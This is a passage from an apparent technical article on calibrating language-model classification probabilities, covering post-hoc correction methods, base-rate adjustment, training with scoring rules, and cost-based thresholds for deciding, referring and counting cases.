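Denney and DiGiuseppe reran seven published studies that compared language models with human judgments. They put the same questions to Jev, GPT-6 Luna (a low-cost OpenAI model) and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a 2021 tweet about content moderation? | Accuracy | 89.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
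| The same for 2023 tweets | Accuracy | 76.2% | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets about court rulings | Correlation with experts | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Type of terrorist attack (nine options) | Accuracy | 71.5% | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| Democracy ratings, from country names | Correlation with experts | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Jev was clearly worse than Luna on both sets of tweets and on sentiment, and better on the democracy ratings. With requests sent one at a time, it answered about three to nine times as fast as Luna. That is far below the speedup of two orders of magnitude in TypeSafe's announcement, but Luna wrote only about four tokens per answer here, and models that reason at length take much longer. All three models cost less than 15 cents per 1,000 decisions.

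When the study asked each question once, Jev had better answer calibration (a lower ECE) than Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks that involved reading a text and had categorical human labels. Jev was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on seven of them. Qwen had a lower ECE than Jev on all four tasks that compared two texts, but Jev had the lower ECE on three of the four that labelled a single text.

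Luna did worse partly because of its token probabilities. When the models compared two political parties by name, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's and 16% of Qwen's. On the terrorist attacks, where Luna stated its probabilities in text instead, it had a lower ECE than Jev. Luna's disadvantage on pairs of survey answers also disappeared when its probabilities were averaged over both orders of the answers. The differences between Luna and Jev may therefore reflect how Luna's probabilities were obtained as much as how Jev was trained.

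The tweet results also come from an easy test of calibration. Denney and DiGiuseppe scored only tweets on which two trained annotators agreed, which left out 6% of the double-coded tweets from 2021 and 14% of those from 2023. A probability near 0.5 is most likely to be right for the excluded tweets, so the test does little to penalize overconfidence on doubtful cases.

### Search results graded by people

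Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, measured class calibration on a task close to abstract screening. They used queries and passages from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations in which human assessors grade search results. There were four grades, and the top two counted as relevant. Zhuang and colleagues gave Jev the official grade definitions in a Score question and added the probabilities of the top two grades to get s.

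They also tested two open decision models, an older language model called FLAN-UL2, and three conventional models for reordering search results. None was calibrated as delivered. In the 2021 data, which contain 2,786 graded query-passage pairs, only 66% of the pairs to which Jev gave a probability of relevance above 0.9 were relevant. The calibration curves they plot for three models lie well below the ideal line, so those models' probabilities were too high.

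Errors of this kind may not show up in a measurement of answer calibration. When every s is too high, the "yes" answers are overconfident and the "no" answers underconfident, so the errors can cancel in the answer ECE. A model can therefore do well in a study like Denney and DiGiuseppe's and poorly on TREC, even if the texts are the same.

| Test of Jev | Cases | Kind of calibration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
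| Denney and DiGiuseppe | Eight political text tasks | Answer | Lower ECE than Luna on all eight when asked once, mixed against Qwen |
| Islam | 1,232 bank messages | Answer | 44% right at 0.6–0.7, 97.5% right at 1.0 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 2,786 search results | Class | 66% relevant above 0.9 |
| Malik and colleagues | 1,500 emails | Class | ECE of 0.159 |

Jev ranked well despite its poor calibration. On eight collections of search tasks, its average ranking score (nDCG@10, where 1 is a perfect top ten) was 0.520 with three relevance levels, compared with 0.474 for FLAN-UL2 and 0.505 for the best conventional model. Perplexity's open decision model, pplx-decider, scored 0.548.

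Zhuang and colleagues then fitted a two-parameter correction to the 2019 judgments and applied it to the 2021 data. The correction removed much of the error for every kind of model, so the resulting Brier scores are a fairer comparison of how well the models assess relevance. Jev scored 0.147 and pplx-decider 0.144, both better than FLAN-UL2 and the conventional models. An open model shared this advantage, which came mainly from better separation of relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

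### Jev or a general model?

Jev's clearest advantage over a general model is convenience. It directly returns s for a yes/no question, so users don't have to find the right token, add up the probabilities of different spellings or discard the probability on other words. This matters most to people who would otherwise use a closed model. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons, while Anthropic returns no token probabilities at all.

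The argument for using Jev is much weaker for someone who can run an open model. Qwen3.8-27B was about as well calibrated as Jev on the political texts, and pplx-decider matched Jev on search results after correction. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation came closer to summing to 1 than Qwen's, but Jev was still not calibrated on TREC. An open model also stays the same until its user changes it, so a threshold tuned on it remains valid, whereas a new version of Jev could require retuning the threshold.

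Jev's numbers are also coarser than token probabilities, because the service rounds them to two decimals. Zhuang and colleagues found many tied documents in its rankings. Going from two relevance levels to three lowered Jev's ranking score by 0.008 when ties kept their original order and raised it by 0.011 when ties were broken at random. In a review where 2.5% of the articles are relevant, a good classifier should give most abstracts a probability near zero, and Jev can't order those that round to the same value, such as 0.00 or 0.01.

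Unlike Jev, general models can also reason before they answer. When Li and Wagle let the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B reason within a fixed token budget, its JevBench accuracy rose from 81.4% to 94.8%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's when it wrote its answers (94.4%). For difficult criteria, this gain could outweigh any difference in calibration. However, probabilities read after a single chain of reasoning tend to be extreme.

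Geuter and colleagues try to combine the two by having the model reason only when its first probability is uncertain, then averaging the log-probabilities from before and after reasoning. If s is 0.60 at first and 0.99 after reasoning, the combined probability is 0.92. This makes sense when the model was unsure because the question was hard. If the abstract contains too little information, though, 0.60 may have been the right answer, and Geuter and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a poor fit for such cases.

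## Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples

Of the search results that Jev gave a probability of relevance above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. Someone who knows this can read "above 0.9" as 0.66. Post-hoc correction does this systematically by fitting a function from reported probability to observed frequency on a sample of labelled cases, then applying it to new cases. The model doesn't change, so this also works for models available only through an interface.

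### Four ways to fit the correction

The first two methods work on the log-odds, x = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 at s = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. For a label-token probability, x equals the score difference z_yes − z_no.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one fitted number, T:

s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / T))

A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. With T = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81. The usual choice is the T with the lowest log loss on the labelled cases, and Plaud and colleagues can fit it even when the interface hides s. Because T is a single number, estimating it takes few labels. Temperature scaling can't correct a leaning towards one class, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves s and 1 − s by the same amount.

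**Logistic scaling**, usually called Platt scaling, fits a slope a and an intercept b:

s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

The intercept b moves all cases towards one class. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore argues that there is little reason to use only one parameter, and reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective on its task. But estimating b requires enough labelled cases of both classes. In a review where 2.5% of articles are relevant, 200 labelled abstracts contain about five relevant ones, which is too few to estimate b reliably.

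Some software applies the logistic formula to s itself instead of to x. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) notes that scikit-learn does this. No values of a and b then leave every probability unchanged, so this version distorts probabilities that were already calibrated.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher s should never mean a lower frequency. It sorts the cases by s and starts with each case's own label, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the cases and gives them all the average of their labels, repeating this until no value is higher than the next. The six abstracts from the first table, in order of s, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The fourth and fifth are in the wrong order, so they merge into 0.5. The third is still higher than 0.5, so all three merge into 0.67. The result is 0 for E and D, 0.67 for C, B and F, and 1 for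 A. The example also shows the method's weakness, which is that a single relevant abstract at the top was enough to produce a probability of 1.

**Binning** sorts the cases into groups by s and replaces each s with the share of positives among the labelled cases in its group. It can fit a relationship of any shape between s and the true frequency, but each group needs enough labelled cases of its own. If the true frequency in a group is 0.8, an estimate from 20 labelled cases has a standard error of 0.09.

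Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth functions did better than binning. They used tabular and image data and tested no language models, but the finding probably carries over, because labels are usually scarce and a smooth curve uses all of them at once.

A stated probability can be exactly 1, which is a problem for the two log-odds methods because x is infinite at s = 1. One has to replace 1 with a slightly lower value, and the choice of value affects the result. With T = 2, replacing 1 with 0.9999 gives a corrected probability of 0.99, but replacing it with 0.995 gives 0.93. Isotonic regression and binning avoid this problem because they use only the order of the values.

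### Correcting s, not c

The choice of input to the correction matters more than the choice of method. For the 1,000 cases in which "yes, 0.8" was right 95% of the time and "no, 0.8" was right 65% of the time, the correction should turn s = 0.8 into 0.95 and s = 0.2 into 0.35.

If temperature scaling changes 0.8 to p, it must also change 0.2 to 1 − p. Since 80% of all the answers are right, the log loss is lowest at p = 0.8, which means T = 1. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and the class ECE at 0.15.

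Logistic scaling fits two parameters, a and b, so it can correct both values exactly. The log-odds of the original probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, are 1.386 and −1.386, and those of the corrected probabilities, 0.95 and 0.35, are 2.944 and −0.619. Solving a·1.386 + b = 2.944 and −a·1.386 + b = −0.619 gives a = 1.285 and b = 1.16.

No function of c alone can make this correction. Every case has c = 0.8, so the function returns the same number for all of them, but the correct value is 0.95 for the "yes" answers and 0.65 for the "no" answers. Correcting confidences with isotonic regression on c has this problem, and an answer ECE near zero won't reveal it.

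One can also keep c and fit a separate correction for each answer. Gupta and Ramdas propose doing this with binning. On their image classifiers, binning had a lower ECE by predicted class than temperature scaling for most networks and numbers of bins. However, the labelled examples have to be split between two fits. If a model answers "yes" to 10% of abstracts, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 "yes" answers. One can label extra "yes" answers to make up for this, because choosing cases by the model's output doesn't change how often a given output is right, whereas choosing them by their true class does.

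### What happens to the ranking

Temperature scaling, and logistic scaling with a positive slope, are strictly increasing functions of s. They keep the abstracts in the same order and leave ties tied, so the class AUROC doesn't change. Sun and colleagues make the same point about resolution, noting that a score with four values still has four after the correction. A reviewer who only sorts by s gains nothing from these corrections. Isotonic regression can even lose some of the order, as it did when it gave C, B and F the same probability of 0.67.

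Temperature scaling preserves the order of cases by prediction confidence q, but an intercept can change it. Before the correction, all 1,000 cases have q = 0.8. Afterwards, the "yes" answers have q = 0.95 and the "no" answers have q = 0.65, so the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong, a program could accept none of the answers before the correction but can accept every "yes" afterwards.

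An intercept can also change the answers. With a = 1.285 and b = 1.16, every s above 0.29 is corrected to a value above 0.5. None of the 1,000 cases has an s between 0.29 and 0.5, but in other data a program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept cases in that range even though the model had answered "no".

### When the base rate changes

A correction that is right for one population is usually wrong for another with a different share of positive cases. If only the base rate has changed, one can fix this without new labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with score s is positive are

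P(y = 1 | s) / P(y = 0 | s) = [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate. If positive cases get the same spread of scores as before, and so do negative cases, the first factor stays the same. To move from base rate π to π′, one therefore multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

new odds = old odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

The base rate in the 1,000 cases is 65%. Suppose the model now screens a collection where the base rate is 10%. The prior odds fall from 1.857 to 0.111, so the odds for each case are multiplied by 0.06. For a corrected s of 0.95, the odds fall from 19 to 1.14, which gives a probability of 0.53. For a corrected s of 0.35, they fall from 0.54 to 0.03, and the probability is also 0.03.

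The correction thus lowers confidence in a "yes" from 0.95 to 0.53 and raises confidence in a "no" from 0.65 to 0.97. Someone who has only the confidence can't tell whether to raise or lower it, so correcting it requires s or the answer.

Multiplying the odds adds a constant, here −2.82, to the log-odds. Adding this constant to the intercept of the logistic correction changes the intercept from 1.16 to −1.65. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so refitting T can't correct for a new base rate.

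Probabilities calibrated on a benchmark often need this correction because benchmark designers balance the classes. Half of the texts in Hu's safety benchmark are harmful. If a classifier's s = 0.9 is calibrated there, the right probability on a platform where 5% of the texts are harmful is 0.32.

The direct way to estimate the new base rate is to label a random sample of the new cases. Another way is to calculate it from how often the model answers "yes". In the example, the model answers "yes" to 73.1% of positive cases and 7.1% of negative ones. If it answers "yes" to 13.7% of the new cases, the estimated base rate is (0.137 − 0.071) / (0.731 − 0.071) = 0.10.

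Both the estimate and the correction fail if the cases within a class look different in the new population, as happened in the MRI study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues. Judging by its accuracies, Gemma-4-12B answered "yes" for about 29% of the patients' negative slices but for 47.5% of the healthy volunteers' slices, which were all negative. Adjusting for the base rate would not have predicted this difference.

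### How many labels are enough

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared all four methods on Laya, a small open decision model. They used 1,065 questions that another language model had written and labelled, and corrected the probability of the top answer. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, fitted a correction for each group, and averaged the ECE over the groups. The average ECE was 0.143 before any correction.

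| Method | Labels per group to cut the ECE by about a third | ECE with all available labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 0.078 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.046 |
| Binning | 40 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic | 80 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling improved little with more than 10 labels. Logistic scaling was better than temperature scaling from 40 labels on. Only 25 of the questions were yes/no, so the table is a rough guide for binary tasks.

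Other studies suggest similar numbers. Sun and colleagues, whose tasks were all binary, found that their calibration set needed at least 40 examples. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 examples helped a lot on mathematics questions, though two of the datasets needed more for a stable improvement. So about 50 labels seem enough to fit a temperature, and one or two hundred are a sensible minimum to fit a logistic correction, provided a few dozen belong to the rarer class.

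The gains are large when labels are plentiful and the model is badly overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of roughly 1,400 texts and tested it on the other half. This cut the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9, and a temperature of 9 turns a probability of 0.999 into 0.68. But this is an answer ECE, and a single temperature can't correct for the difference when "flag" and "do not flag" answers are right at different rates.

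Checking a correction requires labelled examples that were not used to fit it. In Khan and Misri's data, isotonic regression and binning had an ECE of exactly 0 on the cases used to fit them, but 0.108 and 0.059, respectively, on other cases from the same split. A small test set also gives an unreliable estimate. In Khan and Misri's simulations, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of almost 0.20 by chance on the 25 yes/no questions.

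### Does a correction carry over to new data?

A correction fitted on some question sets often works only partly on others, and sometimes makes calibration worse. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they split the questions at random. The fitted temperatures lowered ECE on five of the sets and raised it on two.

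The clearest failures involve models that were already well calibrated. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), applying a temperature raised the ECE for yes/no questions from 0.012 to 0.030 on a different part of the same synthetic data, though it lowered the ECE for multiple-choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) reports that a temperature raised a Turkish decision model's ECE from 0.027 to 0.045 on a new set of support questions, probably because the model had been slightly overconfident on the data used for fitting and the temperature overcorrected elsewhere.

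A single correction for mixed data can also worsen calibration on some kinds of question, even when it improves calibration overall. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that a single temperature lowered the overall ECE of its smallest model from 1.07% to 0.28%, but raised it from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones. These errors are all small, but the increase was larger in Khan and Misri's data. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, and using one temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

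A borrowed correction is therefore worth trying when a model is poorly calibrated, but probably not when its ECE is already around 0.02. Even a correction fitted on the task itself can leave some calibration error. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) fitted temperatures separately for each of its social-science tasks, and the decision models still had ECEs of 0.031 to 0.105.

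### Training a model to state calibrated probabilities

If you have access to the model's weights, you can train it to state better probabilities in the first place, usually by reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. The model reasons, states a probability s, and gets a reward such as −(s − y)², the negative of its squared error against the label y. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

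Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five such rewards on yes/no questions. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and tested it on 965 others. For each question, they gave the model only information from before the outcome.

| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
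|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8), which weights errors near 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

All these rewards are highest on average when the model reports an honest probability, but they didn't work equally well. The trained models also ranked events slightly better, which no post-hoc correction of s could have done.

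Much of the improvement in the Brier score was available without training, though. Shifting all the forecasts in a bin by that bin's calibration gap lowers their mean squared error by the square of the gap. With an average gap of 0.110, the total reduction is at least 0.110², or 0.012, which is more than half of the 0.021 that training gained. (This assumes one knows the gaps exactly, and in practice one has to estimate them from labelled events.)

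The training algorithm can also undermine the calibration that the reward is meant to produce. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the ECE was 0.29. Three alternatives, including GRPO with one step removed, gave an ECE of 0.04 or less with almost the same accuracy.

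GRPO samples several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division teaches the model to exaggerate its probabilities. For example, suppose the true probability of an event is 0.8, the reward is the log score, and three replies state 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. After the subtraction alone, 0.8 has the best expected result (+0.02), and 0.9 has a negative one (−0.02). But the rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen (standard deviation 0.45) than when it does (0.10). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the rare large penalty for overconfidence, and the expected result becomes +0.70 for 0.9, compared with +0.08 for 0.8.

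Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect on prediction-market questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Their best-known configuration, which averages seven forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, had an ECE of 0.062, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market's prices.

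Other work trains c instead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, and rewarded it with

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On questions like those in training, the ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. On other kinds of questions it was 0.21, compared with 0.46, so training has the same trouble with new data as post-hoc correction. None of this was yes/no classification. On such a task, the squared error would be the same for c and s, so this reward would also push the class probability towards the truth. Whether the remaining errors differ between "yes" and "no" would still need checking on labelled cases.

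## Which number a classification task needs

The right number depends on what the user will do with it. A program that discards abstracts must account for how bad it is to lose a relevant one, while a reviewer who reads every abstract, most relevant first, only needs them in a good order. Some tasks need the class probability s, others can use the answer confidence c, and not every task needs calibration.

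### When one error costs more than the other

Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative (a miss) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (a false alarm), and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is positive with probability s, the expected costs are:

cost of deciding "no" = s · C_FN

cost of deciding "yes" = (1 − s) · C_FP

"Yes" is cheaper when (1 − s) · C_FP is less than s · C_FN, which rearranges to

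s > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1, it is 0.25. Among the six abstracts in the first table, this rule accepts A, F, B and C. C is relevant, but the model had answered "no" to it with a confidence of 0.60. Following the model's answers gives a total cost of 4 (one miss and one false alarm), and following the rule gives a total cost of 1. Someone who mistakenly compared c with 0.25 would accept all six abstracts, because every answer has a confidence above 0.25, and would get three false alarms.

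The rule works only if s is calibrated near the threshold. In the earlier example, 35% of the cases with s = 0.2 were positive. The rule dismisses those cases at an expected cost of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 each, while accepting them would have an expected cost of 0.65 each.

A calibrated s remains usable when the costs change. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donor kidneys, where a program either keeps a kidney in the normal allocation sequence or routes it out of sequence. Wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence costs 1 and wrongly taking it out costs β, so the threshold is 1/(1 + β). The study's seven values of β, from 0.1 to 9, give thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.10, and the same calibrated probabilities work for all of them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that if the cost ratio is fixed, calibration at the threshold is enough.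 Elsewhere, s only needs to be on the correct side of the threshold.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled cases

If nobody has checked the calibration, one can choose the threshold directly on labelled cases. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues did this with MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026). One of their tasks was to identify normal chest X-rays in the public CheXpert collection. The model answered "no" to every image, so it found none of the normal ones. But its label-token probabilities separated normal from abnormal images well, with an AUROC of 0.921. On 234 validation images, they picked the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of negative cases the model rejects), which was 0.005. On the 668 test images, this threshold gave a sensitivity of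 0.945 and a specificity of 0.696.

Such a low threshold is a sign of bad calibration. Maximising sensitivity plus specificity is equivalent to weighting a miss by 1/π and a false alarm by 1/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. With these weights, the rule gives a threshold of exactly π, so if the probabilities were calibrated, 0.005 would be the right threshold only if about one image in 200 were normal. In the test set at least 8% were, since a sensitivity of 0.945 requires at least 55 normal images. The tuned threshold makes up for the miscalibration only for this one trade-off between errors, so a hospital that wanted a different trade-off would have to tune again.

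Across all 14 CheXpert labels, stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.819 for label-token probabilities. Reading the label-token probability also took only 78 milliseconds per decision. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same procedure for moderation. The threshold on the probability of a violation is set on validation data to meet a target for precision, recall or cost.

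Without s, the only way to respond to new costs is to change models. Hu compares safety classifiers by the cost of their yes/no answers:

cost per text = (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · λ · (miss rate)

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If 5% of texts are harmful and λ = 1, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.120 per text and Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.181. With λ = 10 the order reverses, to 0.364 and 0.220. Hu therefore recommends OLMo when harmful texts are rare. With λ = 1, however, a program that never flagged anything would cost only 0.05, less than either model. Someone with access to the flag probability could keep one model, adjust its probabilities to the lower base rate and raise or lower the threshold as the costs require.

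### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

Another option is to tell the model the costs and let it decide. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on code review. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged proposed software patches, half of which had failed automated tests. One prompt made accepting a bad patch as costly as rejecting a good one. The other made it ten times as costly and stated the resulting threshold, a failure probability of 1/11 (0.091).

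The costs should change the decision but not the probability that a patch fails. But the reported probabilities differed between the two prompts by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of this is ordinary variation between calls, since the difference was only 2 to 7 points larger than when the same prompt was repeated. For DeepSeek, even this excess could be chance. The clearest sign of a real effect came from Mistral's model. In one set of 80 cases, it reported exactly the threshold printed in the prompt 37 times, and it never reported that number when the prompt didn't contain it.

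The decisions worsened more. Each software issue in the test had one good and one bad patch, so rejecting everything cost 1 per issue. The models' decisions under the 10:1 prompt cost between 1.37 and 3.74. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the cost fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. This was much better than the models' decisions, but the rule accepted at most 2.25% of patches, too few to be useful for reviewing them. The probabilities weren't accurate enough to justify accepting more at a 10:1 cost ratio.

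Asking for a category such as "high risk" causes a similar problem. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even a low probability of disease can count as high risk if missing the disease would be very harmful. The label mixes the probability of disease with the harm of an error, and the reader can't separate them. It is safer to ask for s without mentioning the harm of errors and to apply the threshold in code.

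### Referring cases to a person

Suppose a program can also refer a case to a person at a cost of d, and the person always decides correctly. If both errors cost 1, the better automatic decision has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the program should refer the case when q is below 1 − d. The prediction confidence q is enough because both errors cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the same rule in terms of s, where the program refers cases with s between d and 1 − d, and credits it to Chow (1970).

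On Hu's safety benchmark, if a person reviews the half of the texts with the lowest q, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the other half is 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all texts. OLMo-2-7B's error rate falls only from 32% to 25%, because its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

With unequal costs, referral has to be cheaper than both automatic decisions. It is cheaper than "no" when d < s · C_FN, and cheaper than "yes" when d < (1 − s) · C_FP. The program should therefore refer cases with

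d / C_FN < s < 1 − d / C_FP

Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives these two thresholds and a condition for referral to be worthwhile: d must be less than C_FP · C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN). Otherwise the interval between the thresholds is empty.

If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 3 and a referral costs 0.3, the program refers cases with s between 0.1 and 0.7. A "no" therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.9, but a "yes" needs only 0.7. No single threshold on q can meet both requirements. For an abstract with s = 0.15, deciding "no" has an expected cost of 0.45, so the program should refer it. For another with s = 0.75, deciding "yes" has an expected cost of 0.25, so the program should accept that answer. But q is 0.85 for the first abstract and 0.75 for the second, so any threshold on q that accepts the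 "yes" also accepts the "no". Someone who has c and the answer can set a separate threshold for each answer, which is equivalent to using s.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses answer confidence to decide which content moderation decisions to refer to a person. The method combines token probabilities, stated confidence and other signals to estimate how likely the model's decision is to be correct, and refers the post when the estimate is too low. It weights all errors equally, so removing a harmless post counts as much as leaving up a harmful one. A platform that considers one of these errors worse would also need the class probability.

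Their costs also illustrate the condition for referral. They estimate that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. But with two labels and equal error costs, the likelier answer has an expected cost of at most 0.5, so a calibrated s would never justify a review at that price. Reviews look worthwhile in their formula partly because it counts each caught error twice, by charging for errors that get through and also subtracting the cost of errors that a reviewer catches. (Their models can also reply that the evidence or the policy is inconclusive, and a review of those posts may still be worth the price.)

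### Putting cases in order

A reviewer who wants to see the positive cases first should sort by s, not c, as the first example showed. Sorting doesn't require calibrated scores, but it does require few ties, so a label-token probability usually works better than a stated one.

When the program has already decided every case and a person has time to check only some of them, the person needs a different queue. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the person should start with the lowest q. If the costs differ, the person should start with the decision that has the highest expected cost. For example, if a miss costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost is the smaller of 3s and 1 − s, which peaks at 0.75 when s = 0.25. A case with s = 0.5 has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the person should check the case with s = 0.25 first, even though its q is higher.

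### Estimating how common the positive class is

Some tasks need only the share of positive cases, not a decision on each case. The obvious method is to count the "yes" answers, which *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) calls "classify and count". Another is to average s over all cases, which it calls "probabilistic classify and count". If s is calibrated, the second method gives the correct share on average.

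Suppose a calibrated model answers "yes, 0.9" for 100 of 1,000 abstracts and "no, 0.95" for the other 900. The values of s add up to 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.05 = 135, so about 13.5% of the abstracts are relevant. Counting the "yes" answers gives 10%, which leaves out the 45 relevant abstracts among the rejected ones. Averaging c gives 94.5%, which is the model's expected accuracy, not the share of relevant abstracts.

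*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that works this way. A user types a criterion, such as having stopped a drug because it didn't work, and wants to know within seconds how many of the company's records meet it. The system draws up to 1,000 records at random, has Jev score each one, and converts the scores to probabilities with a table fitted by isotonic regression. It then multiplies the average probability by the total number of records. In the paper's example, 50 of 1,000 sampled patients have a probability of 0.8 and the rest have zero. The average is 0.04, so the estimate for 50,000 patients is 2,000.

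They compared 2,119 such estimates with the counts from a slower process in which a language model judges the promising records. The system's 90% intervals contained the slower count 92% of the time for customers whose data wasn't used in fitting. But the estimates were about 15% too high in total, even though the table was very well calibrated over individual records, with an ECE of 0.0037. The median estimate was 29% too high for criteria with rarer matches than average and 7% too low for criteria with more common ones. Pooling all the records partly cancels these errors, so a small pooled ECE doesn't guarantee a good count for any particular criterion. Sampling 1,000 records per query instead of 500 barely changed the median error, which went from 29.5% to 29.3%.

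Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues tried to remove this bias with a standard correction for a changed base rate, which estimates the new rate from the scores. The correction brought the total close to the truth but raised the median error from 29% to 67%. It assumes that matching records always get the same spread of scores, which is probably false when each criterion is about something different. At the best threshold, counting the records above it had a lower median error than averaging (22% against 30%), but the error rose to 158% at a threshold of 0.1 and 88% at 0.9.

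*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) also calibrates ranges of scores once and reuses them for thousands of estimates a day across hundreds of online experiments. The SignalCount results suggest checking such a system separately for each kind of content it measures. A research project with a single question can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of its own texts and using the labels to correct s. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) suggests spending part of the annotation budget this way, because class probabilities often improve prevalence estimates but language models still don't reliably return calibrated ones.

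### Combining several sources of evidence

By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of the positive class by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence in a positive case divided by its probability in a negative one. Suppose a keyword filter flags 80% of relevant abstracts and 20% of irrelevant ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the model's reply is "no, 0.8", s is 0.2 and the odds are 0.25. The flag raises the odds to 1, so the probability that the abstract is relevant is now 0.5. Someone who used c = 0.8 instead would raise the odds from 4 to 16 and conclude that the abstract is 94% likely to be relevant.

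Combining two models' probabilities also requires the base rate, because each probability already includes it:

combined odds = (odds from model 1) · (odds from model 2) / (prior odds)

If 10% of abstracts are relevant and both models give s = 0.5, the combined odds are 1 × 1 / (1/9) = 9, for a probability of 0.9. The result is higher than 0.5 because each model separately raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Both calculations assume that the sources err independently within each class. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so 0.9 would usually be too high, and fitting each source's weight on labelled cases is better.

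Kudum and colleagues tested whether models can do this update themselves. They showed each code reviewer a warning or an all-clear for a patch and told it how reliable such signals were. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and reliability, multiplying the odds in code gave a better expected Brier score than letting the model revise its own probability. They also fitted a combination of each reviewer's probability and a separate monitoring model's score. For three of the four reviewers, the monitor alone was more accurate than the reviewer, so the monitor's score mostly replaced the reviewer's evidence instead of adding to it. For GPT-5.5, the strongest reviewer, the combination lowered the Brier score only from 0.222 to 0.220, a difference that could be due to chance.

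### Where answer confidence is enough

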